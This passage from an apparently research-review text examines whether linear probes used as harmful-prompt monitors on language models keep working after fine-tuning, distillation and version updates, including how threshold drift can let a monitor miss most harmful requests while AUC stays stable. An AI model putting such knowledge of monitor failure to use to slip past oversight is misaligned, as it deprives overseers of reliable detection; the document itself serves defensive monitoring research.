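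According to Shire and Kim, *Fighting the drift*, an anonymous submission under review at the ICLR 2027 machine-learning conference, reports more limited success. It follows probes through the supervised, preference-based and reinforcement-learning stages of post-training in OLMo-3 7B and Qwen3-4B. Most of the gap between frozen and refitted probes appeared after the supervised stage. Alignment without labels closed much of the gap, but the aligned probe sometimes did worse than the refitted one and sometimes worse than even the frozen one.

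### Rotated directions and working probes

In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) tested much heavier training and found much smaller losses. The experiment used four base models, each with two successors: the developer's own assistant and a distilled model that DeepSeek made by training the base model on 800,000 examples curated with its reasoning model R1.

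Tsatsos trained a probe on each base model with XSTest prompts and applied it unchanged to both successors. Every test used types of prompt that were absent from the probe's training data. The safety direction is the average activation for unsafe prompts minus the average for safe ones, and the angles measure how far this direction rotated.

| Base model | AUC on base model | Rotation, distilled | AUC on distilled | Rotation, assistant | AUC on assistant |
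|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 34.9° | 0.875 | 33.6° | 0.872 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 35.1° | 0.897 | 24.2° | 0.925 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 31.2° | 0.903 | 17.4° | 0.926 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 30.5° | 0.942 | 17.1° | 0.938 |

The AUC changed by −0.011 to +0.027, with no clear relation to the angle. On OR-Bench, a separate set of harmful prompts and harmless ones that sound harmful, it changed by −0.015 to +0.053. Distillation rotated 38 directions built from unrelated labels by comparable amounts, so the rotation was not specific to safety.

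On the distilled version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the frozen probe had an AUC of 0.875, compared with 0.881 for a probe refitted to that model. The safety direction had rotated by an angle θ with a cosine of 0.82. If the frozen probe's weights pointed along the old safety direction, the two classes formed round clouds of equal spread, and nothing changed except the angle, the frozen probe would keep 82% of the refitted probe's separation between the classes. Its AUC would then be about 0.83.

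One reason for the difference is that a probe's weights w may not point along the safety direction δ, because fitting also accounts for how activity varies within each class. Suppose w = (1, 0, 0), and δ changes from (4, 3, 0) to (4, 0, 3). The safety direction has rotated by about 50°, but w·δ is still 4 because the change in δ lies entirely in the probe's null space.

The classes can also move further apart as the direction between them rotates. If δ changes from (4, 0) to (4, 3), it rotates by 37° and grows from 4 to 5. A probe with w = (1, 0) then captures 80% of the available separation but still separates the classes as well as before. Something like this probably happened in the experiment, because probes refitted to the successors scored higher than the original probes did on the base models in all eight cases.

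In the distilled models, the frozen probes kept 88–98% of the available separation, more than the 82–86% that cos θ predicts. In the assistants, they sometimes kept more than predicted and sometimes less, so the angle does not give a reliable lower limit on the separation kept. Tsatsos calls this comparison exploratory because it rests on four model families.

### Why the losses differ so much

The two experiments agree better than their headline results suggest. The probes in the second experiment held up on XSTest, the prompt set on which Duan's probes were most stable, with a median loss of 0.005. But they held up on OR-Bench too, so the choice of prompts is unlikely to fully explain the difference between the experiments.

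How well a frozen probe works after an update probably depends on which tokens it reads. Duan read activations at the last token of a prompt in chat format, while Tsatsos averaged the last eight tokens of the plain prompt, which are the user's own words. In Laubrock's experiments, frozen probes worked well at the tokens of the text but lost accuracy at the last token before the answer. In another test by Duan, probes that read the model's response lost 0.082 in AUC, compared with 0.030 for probes that read the prompt.

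The experiments also treated layers differently. Duan counted all six layers equally, including some a developer would never choose for a monitor, whereas Tsatsos used the training prompts to choose the best layer. This difference explains less than one might expect, because Tsatsos also tested a simpler readout at every layer, and it never lost more than 0.030.

Shire and Kim also fine-tuned a model with LoRA, but averaged the activations over all prompt tokens and chose the layer in advance. Their median loss was 0.009, compared with 0.037 in Duan's LoRA cells. Token position and layer could explain the difference, but the models and data also differed, and Shire and Kim describe the difference as unexplained.

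XSTest probes can also degrade. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) trained them on Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, then fine-tuned the models on 256 or 512 examples of refusals. The probes lost 0.080 to 0.098 in AUC on the smaller model and 0.048 to 0.081 on the larger. In Duan's experiment, by contrast, at most 12% of the XSTest probes lost 0.05 or more after fine-tuning.

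Part of this disagreement may come from the choice of average. Bakker and Louizos report the mean over six layers, which one very bad layer can pull down, but such a layer would barely change Duan's median. When they quantized the smaller model without fine-tuning it, one layer accounted for most of the loss. The training data for refusals also differed. Running both probe recipes on the same fine-tuned models would show how much each factor contributes.

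### Probes that read distances

Bakker and Louizos also tested a probe that depends less on a model's coordinates. They choose a fixed set of example prompts, called anchors, and describe each new prompt by how far its activation u is from the activation v of each anchor, measured as an angle:

s(u, v) = arccos(u·v / (|u||v|)).

With 300 anchors, every prompt becomes a list of 300 angles, and the probe is a linear classifier trained on those lists. A "local" version uses the activations of one layer. A "global" version first joins the activations of several layers, in this test the six that Duan had monitored, into one long vector.

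The table shows the loss in AUC on XSTest after refusal training, as a range over four updates.

| Probe | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.080–0.098 | 0.048–0.081 |
| Anchored, local | 0.040–0.074 | 0.065–0.130 |
| Anchored, global | 0.033–0.042 | 0.001–0.012 |

The global probe was clearly the most stable, but the local version did worse than the standard probe on all four updates to the larger model. Much of the benefit may therefore come from combining layers rather than from the anchors. A standard probe trained on the same six layers together would be a fairer comparison.

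The anchors' activations in these results came from the original model. Bakker and Louizos also recomputed them with the updated model, which tests whether fine-tuning had only rotated each layer's activations. Rotations preserve angles, so in that case the recomputed angles would have been unchanged and the probe would have lost nothing. But the global probes lost between 0.002 and 0.065, and at least 0.032 on the smaller model, so the representational geometry had changed too.

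Anchored probes can also work on a separately trained model. A standard probe moved between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B performed at chance on trivia questions, although the two models have activations of the same size. Global anchored probes kept on average at least 85% of their above-chance AUC when moved between models. But the transfer can fail without warning. In predicting whether a solution to a math problem would be correct, transferred probes scored 0.52 on GPT-OSS-20B, while a probe trained on that model scored 0.79.

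### How a stable AUC can hide a failed threshold

AUC measures only whether harmful prompts score higher than harmless ones. A deployed probe also has a threshold, which the developer usually sets so that the probe flags a small share of harmless prompts, such as 1%. If an update adds the same vector Δ to the activations for every prompt, every score changes by the same amount, w·Δ. The order of the scores stays the same, so the AUC does too, but the scores have moved relative to the threshold.

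Suppose the scores of harmless prompts are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, those of harmful prompts have the same spread around a mean of 3, and the threshold is 2.33.

| Change in scores | AUC | Harmless prompts flagged | Harmful prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.983 | 1% | 75% |
| All rise by 1 | 0.983 | 9% | 95% |
| All fall by 1 | 0.983 | 0.04% | 37% |
| All are multiplied by 1.3 | 0.983 | 3.7% | 89% |

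Users would complain about needless blocking after the rise, but after the fall, perhaps nobody would notice that the monitor was missing most of the harmful requests.

Tsatsos found signs of this problem on OR-Bench. In the base models, the probes at their default threshold flagged 29–42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful. In the distilled models they flagged 38–68%, although the AUC had hardly changed. Thresholds also failed to carry over between prompt sets within one model. A threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest caught only 19–34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench.

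### False alarms after ordinary releases

Shire and Kim measured this directly with 16 updates between public models. They trained probes to detect harmful prompts, set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless ones, and left the probes and thresholds unchanged when they replaced the model. They tested two of the updates on two datasets and the other 14 on one, which gives 18 comparisons.

The share of harmless prompts that the probe flagged rose most when Mistral-7B's assistant version replaced its base model, from 1.01% to 15.12%. The AUC fell from 0.917 to 0.911, which was also the largest AUC change in the 18 comparisons. By Duan's criteria, none of the probes had gone stale.

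The table shows some of the other results. The third column is the factor by which the share of flagged harmless prompts changed.

| Update | AUC before and after | False alarms | Harmful prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, base to assistant | 0.920, 0.921 | × 6.8 | 41% to 68% |
| OLMo-2 7B, base to SFT | 0.973, 0.976 | × 5.9 | 71% to 90% |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, both base | 0.916, 0.916 | × 3.2 | 42% to 57% |
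| OLMo-2 7B, SFT to preference training | 0.986, 0.986 | × 1.05 | 83% to 84% |
| Mistral-7B assistant, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.978, 0.973 | × 0.055 | 74% to 37% |

The Mistral assistant's probe caught half the share of harmful prompts it had caught before the update, which is a more dangerous failure than raising more false alarms. The update from Llama-3 to Llama-3.1 shows that a probe can become less accurate even when the geometry of the representations barely changes. Linear CKA between the two versions was at least 0.993 at every layer, yet false alarms more than tripled.

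False alarms increased more after updates that started from a base model. In the first group of nine comparisons, all starting from base models, false alarms at least doubled in eight. In the second group, mostly updates to models that had already been through some post-training, they at least doubled in two and at least halved in one. However, every model in the first group received plain text, including assistants that normally receive prompts in chat format, while models in the second group received the chat format if they had one. The difference could therefore come from the format as much as from the update. According to Shire and Kim, *The base case*, an anonymous paper under review at ACL Rolling Review, also finds that thresholds move less when the model has already been through post-training.

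Changing the token position could reverse the failure. When Shire and Kim repeated the second group using the last token of the chat format, no update doubled the false alarms, and one update that had previously doubled them at least halved them instead. They also reselected the layers for this test, so the token position may not be the only cause.

### What moved the scores

A change in the average and spread of the harmless scores explains most of the failures. Shire and Kim replaced each old score x by

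μ₁ + (x − μ₀)σ₁/σ₀,

where μ₀ and σ₀ are the mean and standard deviation of the harmless scores before the update, and μ₁ and σ₁ are the same quantities afterwards. In 90% of 63 cells from the second group, this reproduced the change in false alarms to within a factor of 1.5. Shifting the average alone did so in 73%. Most of those cells had barely changed, which makes the test easy. Among the 22 that had, the figures were 77% and 41%.

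Shire and Kim also fine-tuned Mistral-7B's base model on three datasets to see which kinds of training change the scores. After 25 steps on ordinary instructions, false alarms were 1.6 times the target at the worst layer. After 25 steps on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset for safety training, they were 21 times the target. Longer training did not make this worse. Each dataset had only one training run, so some of the difference could be chance. However, a second safety dataset had a similar effect.

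Nearly all of the movement was harmless to the probe. They measured how far the average activation for harmless prompts had moved at one layer, in standard deviations of the activations, and the cosine between this movement and the probe's weights. For the safety data the movement had a length of 51.2 and a cosine of 0.041, so only

51.2 × 0.041 ≈ 2.1

lay along the coding direction. For the ordinary instructions the length was 28.9 and the component along the coding direction about 0.04. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random movement would put on average 0.02% of its squared length along any one direction. The safety data put 0.17% there. That is seven times the expected share but still a tiny part of the whole, and it moved the scores towards the harmful side. This resembles parietal cortex, where most drift lay outside the coding directions but more reached them than chance predicts.

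### Checking and resetting the threshold

A developer can detect the problem by keeping the harmless prompts that set the original threshold, running them through the updated model and counting how many the probe now flags. Shire and Kim tried this at many layers in the first group of updates. The count identified 94% of the cases in which the true rate had at least doubled or halved, and correctly ruled out 89% of the others. A check based on Duan's AUC criteria identified 2% of the changed cases.

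The same prompts can be used to reset the threshold without any new labels. In all nine comparisons of the first group, this brought the share of harmless prompts that were flagged back to between 0.98 and 1.02 times the target.

Resetting the threshold does not always restore detection. With Mistral-7B, the probe caught 40% of harmful prompts before the update. After the update it caught 79%, but it also flagged 15% of harmless prompts. With the threshold reset, it caught 35% of harmful prompts. On the second dataset, detection fell from 71% before the update to 63% after the reset. In the other comparisons, detection after the reset was close to or above its level before the update.

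The stored prompts also have to resemble the prompts users send. *The base case* tested a similar reset for thresholds set at 5% and found it restored the 5% rate only when the harmless prompts came from the same population as those used to set the original threshold.

A developer who repairs a probe by realigning the new activations to the old ones still has to measure its false alarms and may have to reset its threshold. Shire and Kim fitted two kinds of map from the new activations to the old ones and kept the original probe and threshold. Both maps preserved the AUC. However, the share of harmless prompts flagged stayed more than a factor of 1.5 from its target in all nine tests of the first group with a map fitted by ridge regression, and in six of the nine with a map restricted to rotations and reflections.
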